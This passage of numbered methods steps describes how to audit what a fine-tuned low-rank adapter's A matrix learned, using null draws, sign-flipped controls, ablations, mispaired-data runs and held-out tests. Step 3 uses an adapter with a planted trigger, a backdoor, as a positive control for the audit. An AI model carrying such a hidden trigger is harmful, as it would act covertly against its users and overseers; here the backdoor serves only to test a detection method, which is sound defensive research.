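3. Run the whole procedure on an adapter with a planted trigger, trained at a similar rank and learning rate. If it misses the planted trigger, a negative result on the real adapter means little. Luo and colleagues ran known positive cases through their audit for this reason.

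4. Compute A − A₀, and report its size, its singular values and how much of it lies along the strongest directions of Σ. Measure its response to real inputs as well.

5. Score the trained A, A₀, the displacement alone and a set of fresh draws on the same held-out texts. Any person or model writing labels should not know which matrix the texts came from. Twenty draws are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and 99 for a p-value of 0.01. A score that needs no labels, such as how well the response separates the named inputs from others, makes thousands of draws affordable.

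6. Replace the displacement with copies whose signs are flipped in Σ's principal directions, and repeat the scoring. Report the cosines between the copies and the original. If the copies score as well as the original and don't resemble it, A has turned towards common inputs and the specific label is unsupported.

7. Put A₀ back into the adapter while keeping the trained B, and check whether the behaviour on the named inputs disappears. Then train a new B with A frozen at A₀ to find out whether the task needs a trained A at all.

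8. Train from at least three different starts, once on the real data and once with the inputs paired with the wrong outputs, using the same A₀ for both runs in each pair. Compare the displacements by signed cosine. If A learned the task, real runs from different starts should agree with one another more than they agree with the mispaired runs.

9. Test any label that survives on a second text collection. Include near misses, which resemble the named inputs without belonging to them.
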